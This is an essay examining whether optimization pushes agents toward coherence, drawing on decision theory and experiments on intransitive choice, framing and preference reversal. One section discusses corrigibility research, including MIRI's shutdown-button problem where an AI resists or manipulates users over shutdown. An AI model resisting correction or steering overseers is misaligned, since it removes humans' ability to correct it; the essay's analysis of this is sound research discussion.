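# What surviving human incoherence shows about the pressure on agents to become coherent

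## The claim that optimization removes incoherence

In decision theory, an agent is coherent if its preferences and beliefs fit together as expected utility theory requires. A diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to pasta and pasta to soup is incoherent. So is a patient who accepts an operation with a 90% survival rate but refuses it when the surgeon describes the same odds as a 10% death rate. For about two decades, some AI theorists have argued that strong optimization removes incoherence, because an incoherent agent keeps losing things it values. Several of them add that an agent that has become coherent around its own goals will resist changes to those goals, which makes lasting deference to human correction hard to build.

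Humans are the best-studied test of the claim that optimization removes incoherence. Natural selection has worked on them for a very long time, and they lose money in markets when they make mistakes. Yet they still contradict themselves, and they still defer to authority because their parents and teachers raised them to. Whether that counts against the theorists depends first on what exactly they claim, and then on why the incoherence has lasted.

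### Expected utility and the money pump

The expected utility of an option is the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, starts from money: a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. Expected utility theory replaces the pounds with utilities, which are numbers for how desirable the agent finds each outcome, and the coin's objective chances with credences, which are the agent's own degrees of belief. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

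EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(*s*) is the agent's credence in that state, and U(*s*, *a*) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in it.

Nobody needs to do this sum consciously to count as coherent. A mathematical result (a representation theorem) shows that anyone whose preferences obey four rules, the axioms, will act as if maximizing expected utility:

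- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble with a high enough chance of A and a small enough risk of C is better than B, and some gamble with a high enough risk of C is worse.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, whatever it gets the rest of the time.

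The usual argument for coherence is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with a sure loss. The standard example in AI circles comes from *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a 2015 Arbital page by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who adapted it from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Someone in Berkeley would rather be in San Francisco and pays $50 for a taxi. In San Francisco they would rather be in San Jose, and pay another $50. In San Jose they would rather be in Berkeley, and pay $50 to go back. They have spent $150 to end up where they started, and may be ready to go round again. The trip is a dominated strategy, meaning that another available option is better by the agent's own standards. Staying put would have left them in the same place with more money.

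A subtler money pump, based on the Allais paradox, exploits violations of independence. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has zero utility, the first preference requires the utility of $1 million to be more than 0.9 times that of $5 million, and the second requires it to be less. No utility function allows both. Yudkowsky shows how someone with these preferences can lose money in a game with a switch and two ten-sided dice. The switch starts at the 10% chance of $1 million, and the player pays a penny to move it to the 9% chance of $5 million. If the first die comes up 9, moving the switch back guarantees the million, so the player pays a second penny to do that. If it comes up anything else, the player wins nothing in either position. The player would therefore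 have been better off leaving the switch alone, however the dice fell.

### From costly behaviour to coherent agents

Arbital's argument builds on these examples. Its first premise is that violations of coherence in general correspond to self-defeating behaviour of this kind. The second is that optimization tends to remove such behaviour, even if nobody objects to irrationality as such. A traveller who has spent $150 to get nowhere can notice the waste and change. Programmers who see their system behave this way will fix it. A program that learns from rewards will collect less by looping than by staying put, and a selection process will give a looping program a lower score. Each of these responds to one particular loss, and removing enough of these losses removes most of the incoherence.

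Optimization removes incoherent behaviour only where the agent can drop it with a reasonable amount of computation, and no finite mind can be perfectly coherent. For example, an agent should never judge a theorem and a lemma together to be more probable than the theorem alone. But if it is asked about the theorem first, and the lemma makes the theorem easier to prove, hearing of the lemma may raise its estimate. Yudkowsky therefore makes a weaker claim, that humans will be unable to predict any large violation of coherence in a sufficiently optimized agent. If humans can easily foresee a violation, the agent can easily find it too, and a violation large enough to matter will do enough damage to be worth removing.

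He adds several caveats. Some process might be strong enough to produce a very capable agent yet be sure to overlook one form of incoherence, though the agent's own efforts at self-improvement would have to overlook it too. Some incoherences might do no damage, so no one would have a reason to remove them. An undiscovered alternative to expected utility theory could be better. And someone might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on enormous computing power while preventing it from modifying itself. He concludes that a safe way of developing AI should not rely on advanced agents being coherent.

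These concessions mean that human incoherence cannot refute the claim as worded, since a defender can always reply that humans are not sufficiently optimized. But human incoherence does give evidence about how much optimization would count as sufficient.

### How the pressure could act, and how strongly

Coherence pressure is any process that makes an agent less incoherent because incoherence puts the agent at a disadvantage. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes three ways this could happen. An agent may notice that its preferences defeat one another and reform itself. The process that makes the agent, whether deliberate design or selection for success, may favour more coherent versions. Coherent agents may also outcompete incoherent ones. Grace works out only self-reform in detail and expects the other two to be similar, though she says she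 has not thought them through. Much of the evidence from firms, markets and animals concerns the other two.

Her example of self-reform is an imaginary shopping assistant. It signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 to add morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for coming only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for less than they first got for $5. If the assistant really prefers its owner to have more money, it has a reason to change its policy.

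Grace concludes only that the pressure is evidently not so strong that humans get "whipped into coherence in mere hundreds of thousands of years", since people remain "insistently incoherent" on the Allais paradox. She cautions that a process that is slow in one setting may be fast in another, because computers have done in a short time things that took humans hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. Other forces may also have pushed humans away from coherence. For example, a social animal can gain from hypocrisy, which looks like incoherence from outside.

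AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by Grace, lists four conditions that must hold before an agent becomes coherent without outside help. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, which may involve logical relations among many preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority. The prospect of loss must motivate the agent to become coherent, and the agent must be able to change its own preferences. If any of these conditions fails, the agent won't change on its own, even though it has an incentive to. The page concludes that, for all anyone knows, the pressure is so weak "as to be often irrelevant".

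### Objections to the premises

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, breaks the argument into premises and attacks each. One premise, EXPLOITABILITY, is that a money pump exists for every axiom. He finds no money pump for continuity. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C, but will not accept any risk of C for the sake of A, will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of C and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. That is odd, but it does not guarantee a loss. This gap matters little here, because the familiar human inconsistencies concern transitivity and independence, and Bales thinks one could reasonably keep continuity as a simplifying assumption.

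The dispute over completeness is more serious. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose argument Bales cites, holds that no money pump shows that advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. If a person torn between two careers were indifferent, an extra dollar of salary for one would settle the matter. Usually it does not, so their preferences have a gap. Such a person might swap career A for career B, then swap B for a slightly worse version of A, and end up with something plainly worse than they had. They can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. This policy never requires them to act against a preference, provided that their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the offers. If Thornley is right, an agent could violate expected utility theory for ever without ending up worse off, and so would face no pressure to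 change. Bales suspects that the pump for completeness does succeed when the aim is only to predict behaviour, but he leaves the question open.

His other main target is the premise he calls AVOIDANCE, that advanced AI will not be exploitable. He considers institutions that operate under heavy competition, such as companies, whose boards decide by majority vote. Majority voting can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, even though each member is consistent. Boards still vote this way, presumably because being exploitable does them little harm or because voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

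Bales thinks the same may hold for AI. A money pump that nobody operates costs nothing, and an adversary who wants to take advantage of someone usually has easier methods, such as lying. Against these thin benefits stand real costs. Effort that goes into tidying preferences could go into, say, understanding the stock market instead, and full expected utility reasoning is computationally intractable unless the agent describes the world coarsely. There is also a cost by the incoherent agent's own standards. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can only build a coherent successor by dropping one of those preferences, and the successor may then spend resources to get A rather than C, which its maker regards as a change for the worse. What survives is a weaker premise: considerations of exploitability will push AI towards coherence, mostly in common situations and where exploitation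 is a live risk. (Bales's remaining objection, that any behaviour counts as coherent under some utility function, matters for how to read experiments on circular choice.)

### Why deference is supposed to be anti-natural

Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let its makers correct, change or shut it down. MIRI proposed it as a research goal in 2014, as a safeguard for developers who will not get an AI's goals right on the first attempt. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces MIRI's explanation of why corrigibility proved so difficult to achieve. The explanation comes from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

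Part of the explanation is that almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody replaces it. The companion's page *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”* gives the example of a pill that would make a person want to murder people. The person would enjoy the murders after taking it, but refuses because they currently don't want anyone murdered. An AI with slightly wrong goals has the same reason to resist its developers' corrections.

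MIRI's researchers tried to design around this in a toy problem. An AI should follow instructions, scored by a utility function U1, until someone presses a button, and then shut down cleanly, scored by U2. An AI that maximizes U1 will try to keep the button unpressed. An alternative is to have it maximize a combined function that equals U1 if nobody presses the button and U2 if somebody does. The AI then prefers whichever outcome is easier to score well on, so it will either scare its users into pressing the button or prevent them from pressing it. Rescaling the two functions so that the AI expects the same score from each works only briefly, because the next setback lowers the score it expects from U1 and makes shutdown more attractive. Workshops with professional mathematicians produced no good solution.

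Yudkowsky's anti-naturality claim is that deference to correction goes against the way capable goal-directed agents reason. On this view, an agent will use the same thinking to get around a programmer's constraint as it uses to get around a technical obstacle. Coherence matters here because the toy agents are expected utility maximizers from the start. If optimization reliably turns capable agents into something similar, the failures in the toy problem predict failures in real systems. Otherwise, they may only show that one idealized kind of agent is hard to correct.

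A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* asks why animals fit the axioms so badly if evolution discovered agents and then optimized them a great deal, and suggests that much of the answer is that computation takes resources. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that no human or other animal shows strong coherence, so perhaps Yudkowsky's word "anti-natural" applies to coherence itself. Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from humans. Natural selection optimized them for reproductive success, and they did not end up deferring to it. He thinks people raised in strict obedience to a bizarre alien would also stop deferring to it once they had thought through what their own values implied. *Simplifying Corrigibility* narrows the claim to one component, the acceptance of shutdown, and observes that people largely resist having their values changed but are often over-cautious of their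 own accord.

Both sides appeal to humans, but incoherence and deference are separate traits, since a person can be incoherent and stubborn, or coherent and obedient. The fact that people are still incoherent bears on whether optimization produces the kind of agent that the toy problem assumes. Their continued deference to others bears directly on the anti-naturality claim, although deferring to a parent or an officer is much less than letting someone rewrite one's goals.

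### Four reasons why incoherence might survive

The loss from incoherence may be small or rare. If so, the pressure to become coherent is real but grows with the stakes, and incoherence should fade where people stand to lose a lot. An AI system that makes millions of decisions, or deals all day with people looking for its weaknesses, would face far more pressure than a shopper does.

Alternatively, the loss from incoherence may be considerable but the process that corrects it weak. A shopper may never see the total, or may see it and be unable to change the habit, or the market may have no way to drive shoppers out. Human incoherence would then provide little evidence about AI, since a stronger process could remove the incoherence that evolution and commerce did not. Whether training is such a process depends on how it differs from natural selection.

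A third possibility is that the process is strong but rewards something other than coherence, as with Grace's hypocrites. This would weaken the general argument most, because it would no longer follow that a heavily optimized agent is coherent. It is also the most useful explanation for anyone who wants to build deference, because it implies that a trait can last under heavy optimization as long as the optimization rewards it.

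Finally, behaviour that looks incoherent may be coherent. In one of Grace's examples, a traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. This is not a money pump, because the traveller wanted the visit. Such cases give no evidence about how strong the pressure toward coherence is. They can still matter for deference, because if a person values obeying a trusted authority, then obedience and coherence are compatible in at least one kind of mind.

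We can often tell these explanations apart by observation. If incoherent behaviour disappears when the stakes rise, it persisted because it did little harm. If it disappears when people get clear, frequent feedback, it persisted because nothing was correcting it. If it survives both changes, it is more likely that something rewards it or that the observer has misdescribed what the person wants.

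## Tversky's gambles and whether people choose in circles

Before explaining why human incoherence has lasted, we have to be sure it exists. Transitivity is a good place to check, because it is the simplest of the four axioms and anyone who breaks it is vulnerable to the most basic kind of money pump. Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about whether people break it, and much of the argument concerns five small gambles that Amos Tversky designed in the 1960s.

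### Five gambles and a rule of thumb

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) arranged a set of gambles so that the chance of winning rises as the prize falls. Anyone who doesn't win gets nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
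| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble had its own card, which showed the prize as a number and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. Subjects could see at once that $5.00 is more than $4.75, but the difference between a disc that is 7/24 black and one that is 8/24 black is hard to judge. They could not calculate expected values.

Tversky guessed that some people would ignore small differences in the chance of winning. They would take the bigger prize when two discs seemed about equally likely to win, and the better chance when one was clearly more likely to. Someone who follows this rule and treats 1/24 as negligible will choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, each time for an extra 25 cents. But A and E differ by 4/24, which is too much to ignore, so the same person chooses E over A, completing a circle. The rule can be reasonable. Tversky compares it to the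 policy of an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, and so treats applicants within three IQ points of each other as equal and hires the more experienced one.

Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session, where they chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and three times between A and E. Tversky invited back eight because their answers already fitted the rule. They had taken the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs, but had taken E over A. In five weekly sessions these eight chose 20 times between each of the ten possible pairs, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. At the end of a session they played one of their chosen gambles for real, and the winnings were their only pay.

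Subject 1 chose A over B 15 times out of 20, B over C 17 times, C over D 16 times and D over E 17 times. But he chose E over A 17 times. Six of the eight subjects had majority choices that ran in a circle, always in the predicted direction. Tversky calculated that chance was unlikely to explain the pattern for five of them.

The circles depended on the spacing of the gambles. When Tversky gave 36 other students the preliminary test, 13 met his criterion with the original five gambles. Only 6 met it when he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, and only 8 when he narrowed the gaps between the prizes. In a second experiment he showed students pairs of imaginary college applicants, with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Among the 15 students whose preliminary answers suggested they were following the rule, about 31% of all sets of three applicants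 produced a circle. Noise around transitive preferences would have produced about 20%, and the rule about 30%.

After the gambles, one subject described his rule for choosing almost exactly as Tversky had guessed it. Asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he thought not but wasn't sure. The great majority of subjects said that people are transitive and ought to be. Tversky suggests that people rarely notice their own intransitive choices because they choose in sequence and the options they turned down are usually gone. His example is a man buying a car for $2,089 who adds power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each costs little next to the price of the car. He ends up with a $2,593 car and may now prefer the basic model, since he would never have paid $504 for all the extras at once.

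Tversky doubted that choosing in circles was irrational. Comparing options feature by feature saves effort and usually gives a good answer, unless the options are designed to exploit the shortcut, as they were in his experiments. His view is close to Bales's point that people lose nothing to a money pump nobody operates, and it supports the explanation that incoherence survives because the loss is small or rare.

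### Why a majority circle proves little

People often answer differently when they face the same choice twice, so Tversky could not rely on a single circular set of answers. He counted a person as preferring whichever gamble they chose more than half the time. His test, weak stochastic transitivity, requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time.

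In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argued that someone can fail this test without ever having an intransitive preference. Suppose a person's ranking of three options changes from moment to moment, and that they hold the rankings ABC (from best to worst), BCA and CAB a third of the time each. They prefer A to B under ABC and CAB, B to C under ABC and BCA, and C to A under BCA and CAB, so they hold each of these preferences two-thirds of the time. Their majority choices form a circle, although every ranking they hold is transitive. The same arithmetic produced the cyclic vote of Bales's company board, with board members in place of one person's successive rankings.

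Such changes can have good reasons. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a professor who, offered two places to meet her student, always picks the nearer one. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so over a term her choices look circular, though she always wants the shorter walk. Somebody whose ranking changes for no reason has a more serious problem, since a trader who caught them at the right moments could sell them the same thing again and again. But the fault would be instability rather than intransitivity, because transitivity concerns only how preferences fit together at one time.

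A better test uses the actual percentages. If someone prefers A to B 90% of the time and B to C 90% of the time, then both preferences must hold together at least 80% of the time, and whenever they do, a transitive person also prefers A to C. So they must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In general, writing P(A, B) for the probability that the person chooses A over B,

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

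Under the triangle inequality, the probability of choosing A over B, plus that of choosing B over C, minus that of choosing A over C, cannot exceed 1. A person whose probabilities are 90%, 90% and 70% satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but breaks the triangle inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. A person who switches equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB is exactly at the limit, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. With five options there are twenty such inequalities. In an experiment that forces a choice every time, a person's percentages satisfy all twenty if and only if some mixture of transitive rankings would produce them.

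Tversky's Subject 1 breaks six of the triangle inequalities. For example, he chose A over C 70% of the time and C over E 60% of the time, but A over E only 15% of the time, and 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. With only 20 choices per pair, though, these percentages are rough, and Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that sampling luck could easily account for the violations (p = 0.34). Only one of Tversky's eight subjects broke the inequalities by a clearly significant margin, and another was borderline. The mathematical psychologists Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had already shown in 1985 that Tversky's original significance test was faulty, and that under a correct test only one subject violated even weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

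They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students at the University of Illinois. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of gambles. One set was Tversky's with the prizes adjusted for inflation, one had equal expected values to make the choices harder, and one offered non-cash prizes such as 40 film rentals. One student violated the triangle inequalities significantly in both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did in the non-cash set. Two violations in 54 tests is about what chance would give. The test was reasonably sensitive. It detected violations 77% of the time in simulations that picked choice probabilities at random from those that no mixture of transitive rankings allows.

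### Separating errors from preferences

Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist at California State University, agrees that the evidence that people choose in circles is weak, but he thinks the triangle inequality is also the wrong test. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011), he describes a person who makes the same three choices in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In the other 34 they prefer B to A, C to B and A to C. Their choices are intransitive in every round, yet they pass the test. They choose A over B 66% of the time, B over C 66% and A over C 34%, and 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which is below the limit of 1. These percentages are almost the same as those of the person with three transitive rankings, so researchers have to look at the whole pattern of answers in each round to tell the two apart.

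Birnbaum's true-and-error method separates real preferences from slips by presenting every choice twice in each round, with other questions in between. He assumes that a person's real preferences stay fixed within a round and that slips happen independently. If a person slips on a given choice with probability *e*, they will contradict themselves between its two appearances with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so an 18% rate of contradiction means that *e* is 10%. Three choices have eight possible patterns of answers, two of them circular. Once the slip rates are known, researchers can estimate how often each pattern reflects real preferences.

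In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) applied the method to modified versions of Tversky's gambles. In a condition with 327 participants and prizes a hundred times larger than Tversky's, they estimated that about 1% of people were truly intransitive. Among the 183 who contradicted themselves least, 77% held the same transitive ranking.

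Birnbaum also doubts that Tversky's rule explains the circles that do occur. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted any version of it. One of his tests offers a choice between a 5% chance of $4.25, otherwise $3.25, and a 5% chance of $7.25, otherwise $1.25. About 95% of people take the first gamble. When the 5% becomes 95% in both gambles, only 7% do. Somebody who compared the gambles one feature at a time would ignore the percentages, because they are the same in both, and so would not switch. Birnbaum suspects that the few real circles come from an illusion, in which two discs showing nearly equal chances look identical. If so, the circles are evidence about eyesight more than about preference. But Rob Ranyard, a British psychologist, had found circles in a 1977 replication that gave the chances as numbers.

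Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020), in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, reanalysed Tversky's data and six replications with a different model of how people choose. They assume that a person compares prize with prize and chance with chance, then weighs the two differences against each other. Someone who uses all the information in this way can still choose in circles if the two differences grow at different rates. Suppose that a gap of *d* steps along the list of gambles feels like *d* units of prize and 0.4*d*² units of chance. The person then picks the gamble with the bigger prize when the two are one step apart (1 against 0.4) or two steps apart (2 against 1.6), but the one with the better chance when they are three steps apart (3 against 3.6) or four (4 against 6.4).

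About a third of the participants across the seven studies fitted a model of this sort that predicts circular majorities, including 5 of 18 in Tversky's study, 10 of 29 in one replication and 14 of 30 in another. In the Illinois experiment, Ranyard and colleagues found four violators where Regenwetter and colleagues had found one. They concede that a transitive model fits about a third of the people in the circular group equally well, which leaves roughly a fifth of all participants whose choices were unambiguously circular. They still judge circularity by weak stochastic transitivity, which they defend by assuming that each person's preferences stay the same throughout a study. That assumption is shaky, because Birnbaum found that 15 of the 18 Illinois students gave more similar answers in rounds close together than in rounds far apart.

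Their later review, *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), avoids part of this difficulty by summarizing Bayesian analyses of Tversky's data and four replications. These analyses measure how strongly each person's choices count for or against transitivity. They give strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for more than 20% of participants, and against the triangle inequality for about a quarter. A person who switches between transitive rankings can fail the triangle inequality only by chance. But someone who makes errors much more often on one pair than on the others could also fail it, so noise remains a possible explanation.

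Economists have recently tried to rule out noise by timing people. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, rely on two old findings, that people answer easy questions more accurately than hard ones and also more quickly. If somebody is close to indifferent they will be slow, and a slip is more likely. So a circle that comes from slips should contain at least one slow choice. They suppose that a person chooses *x* over *y* when

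*v*(*x*, *y*) + *ε* > 0,

where *v* is the strength of the preference and *ε* is random noise that can differ from pair to pair. For a transitive person *v*(*x*, *y*) is just the difference between two utilities, but the model does not require this. The aim is to work out from choices and response times together whether *v* is positive, whatever form the noise takes.

In one existing dataset, the average participant's majority choices were circular in 20.6% of the possible cycles, and in just over half of those circles every choice was faster than that participant's median. In another dataset the figure was 15.4%, and every choice was fast in 90% of the circles. Circles made up entirely of fast choices were therefore 11% and 14% of all possible cycles. This count can't rule out people whose ranking changes between sessions, since they might decide quickly every time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues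 designed their formal test to cover that case too, and they conclude that a substantial proportion of the violations are genuine. In the most common circles, as with the car buyer, people accept a series of small trades, such as a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance, and then undo them all in one large trade.

These estimates run from 1% of people to a third, partly because the researchers count different things in different data. Most people probably choose transitively among gambles like these, and a minority do not. Transitive choice does not always reflect careful thought. Ranyard and colleagues classified 8 of the 18 Illinois students as attending to only one feature, for example always taking the better chance of winning. Anyone who does that will be perfectly transitive, but only because they ignore the other feature.

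### Redescribing the outcomes

Even a genuine circle may be consistent if the person cares about something the experimenter left out. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) report that most theorists, though not all, think it irrational to violate transitivity, and they list regret theory among the models that allow violations. In this theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden developed, people care about both what they win and what they would have won with the other option.

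A person draws a ball from a bag with equal numbers of red, white and blue balls. Gamble A pays £10 on red, £20 on white and £30 on blue. Gamble B pays £20, £30 and £10, and gamble C pays £30, £10 and £20. All three offer the same chances of the same prizes, so an expected utility maximizer who cares only about money is indifferent between them. But B pays £10 more than A on red and on white, and £20 less on blue. If missing out on £20 hurts more than twice as much as missing out on £10, the person chooses A over B, and by the same reasoning B over C and C over A.

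The circle disappears if we describe the outcomes in more detail. Winning £10 when the other gamble would have paid £30 is worse than winning £10 when it would have paid £20. So "A when B was the alternative" and "A when C was the alternative" are different options, and nobody has chosen in a circle among the same three.

The philosopher John Broome worked out the general form of this move, notably in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. His example is a man called Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than climb in the Alps, because climbing frightens him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he would rather climb than stay at home, because turning down the climb would be cowardly. Maurice is not confused, because there is nothing shameful about staying at home when the alternative is Rome.

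If we could always count an option as a different outcome when the alternatives changed, nobody could ever be intransitive, because no option would appear in two choices. Broome therefore allows two outcomes to count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Outcomes can differ because one involves cowardice, but not merely because a different card lay next to the option on the table. This rule keeps transitivity from becoming empty, but it makes coherence depend on a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about, which the axioms don't supply.

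Tversky's subjects are hard to excuse on these grounds. None of them claimed that E became more attractive because A lay beside it. When the experimenter showed one student in the applicant study that his choices ran in circles, he replied, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when he heard Tversky's rule, he called it a reasonable way to choose and said he had probably used it. He accepted both the rule and the principle it breaks.

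### Shah, Grace and Ngo on what counts as incoherent

Bales's remaining objection is that any behaviour can be redescribed as coherent. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this argument in 2018 against the idea that coherence makes an AI goal-directed. For example, a robot might do nothing but twitch. If we assign a utility of 1 to every history of the world in which the robot makes exactly the twitches it does make, and 0 to every other history, the robot perfectly maximizes expected utility. A proof that advanced AI systems will be coherent would therefore imply nothing about what they will do. On this view, the taxi passenger who pays $150 to end up back in Berkeley may simply like going round in taxis, and no experiment could show that a person, or anything else, is incoherent.

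In her 2021 essay, written partly as a reply, Grace argues that an observer can always invent preferences that would make a piece of behaviour consistent, but that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has. A utility function that favours every bad trade made by the shopping assistant in her example would fit its behaviour, but the assistant wants its owner to have more money, so it still has a reason to change.

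Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied in the comments that Grace had not explained what these inner preferences are. The closest she came was to suggest that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances. That defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's objection applies again. Ngo says that nobody yet knows what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximizer, and that theorems about idealized agents make the notion look clearer than it is, though he does not say that Grace's claim is false. He compares the notion to a computer game character's health points. One could prove theorems about health points, but the theorems would not show that real people have them.

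Ngo is right that a general definition is missing, and this matters most for unfamiliar minds. It matters less for humans, because we have evidence about their preferences apart from the choices in dispute. Tversky's students could say what they valued, and the time people take to choose partly indicates how strongly they prefer one option. Both kinds of evidence can be wrong, but together they make it reasonable to say that some people's choices conflict with what they themselves accept.

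There is also some evidence that the conflict pushes people towards coherence, as Grace expects. Tversky cites a 1965 study of business executives by Kenneth MacCrimmon, which indicated that people tend to revise their intransitive choices when confronted with them. But the students in Tversky's main experiment, whom nobody confronted, kept making the same choices for five weeks, with real money at stake, and did not notice that they were intransitive.

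## What inconsistent choices cost and whether experience corrects them

Tversky's circles affected a minority of people, who lost little by them. Two other inconsistencies are much more common. In the framing effect, people change their choice when the same options are described differently. In preference reversal, they choose one option but put a higher price on the other. The pressure these put on people to become coherent depends on how much people lose by them and whether they learn from the losses.

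### The disease problem

In 1981 Tversky and his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. Programme A would save 200 people. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% of the students chose A. Another group read the same story with the programmes described by deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Programme D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although C is the same programme as A.

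Each student saw only one version, so no student gave inconsistent answers. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have chosen the safe programme under one description and the gamble under the other. Expected utility theory treats 200 survivors out of 600 as the same outcome regardless of wording. "200 people will be saved" might, however, mean at least 200, which would make A better than C. Otherwise Broome's rule doesn't justify treating A and C differently, because the wording gives nobody a reason to prefer one to the other.

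Nobody loses money over an imaginary disease. The cost of a framing effect is that whoever writes the description can largely decide the choice.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Preference reversal has a more direct cost. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. In one pair, the "P bet" gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The "$ bet" gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. They suspected from earlier work that people choose between bets mainly by the chances but price them mainly by the prize. If so, many people would choose the P bet and then set a higher selling price on the $ bet.

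In their first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between the bets in six such pairs. About an hour later they stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 73% priced the rejected $ bet higher every time they had chosen the P bet. The opposite mistake was rare, and 83% never made it. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose. The ratings were as high for the choices they later reversed as for the others, so the students were not indifferent between the bets.

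Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people naming a price start from the amount to win and adjust it downwards for the risk of not winning, but not far enough. This hardly affects the P bet, whose prize is almost certain, but leaves the price of the $ bet much too high. The students priced the $ bets $3.56 above their expected value on average, and the P bets 7 cents below. People who only choose between bets have no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this account. The size of the possible losses strongly predicted people's choices, the size of the prizes predicted their prices, and neither predicted both.

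A trader could profit from this. Suppose someone prefers the P bet to the $ bet, but values the P bet at $4 and the $ bet at $6. The trader sells them the $ bet for $6, lets them swap it for the P bet, and buys the P bet back for $4. The person ends up with no bet and $2 less than before.

Students may not try very hard on imaginary questions, so Lichtenstein and Slovic also ran a version with real payments. They asked 14 students for each choice and each price three times, reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. The students still priced the $ bet higher in 56% of the cases in which they had chosen the P bet.

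Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then moved the experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran it as a game. Players bought 250 chips with their own money. They first chose between bets and played the ones they chose, and later named a selling price for each bet separately. A spin of the roulette wheel produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the dealer bought the bet. Otherwise the player had to play it. The best strategy under this rule is to state exactly what the bet is worth to you, because a higher price risks turning down good offers and a lower price risks accepting bad ones.

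Over ten weeks, 44 people, seven of them casino dealers, completed 53 games of one to four hours each. Players priced the $ bet higher 81% of the time after choosing the P bet, but priced the P bet higher only 10% of the time after choosing the $ bet. Reversals were nearly as common with unfavourable bets, which players had to pay to avoid, so players were probably not asking high prices just to keep gambling.

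Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that the cause was how people process information, not a lack of motivation. The stakes were modest, though. Players could choose chips worth up to $5, but nobody chose any worth more than 25 cents, and most games used 5-cent chips.

### Whether higher stakes help

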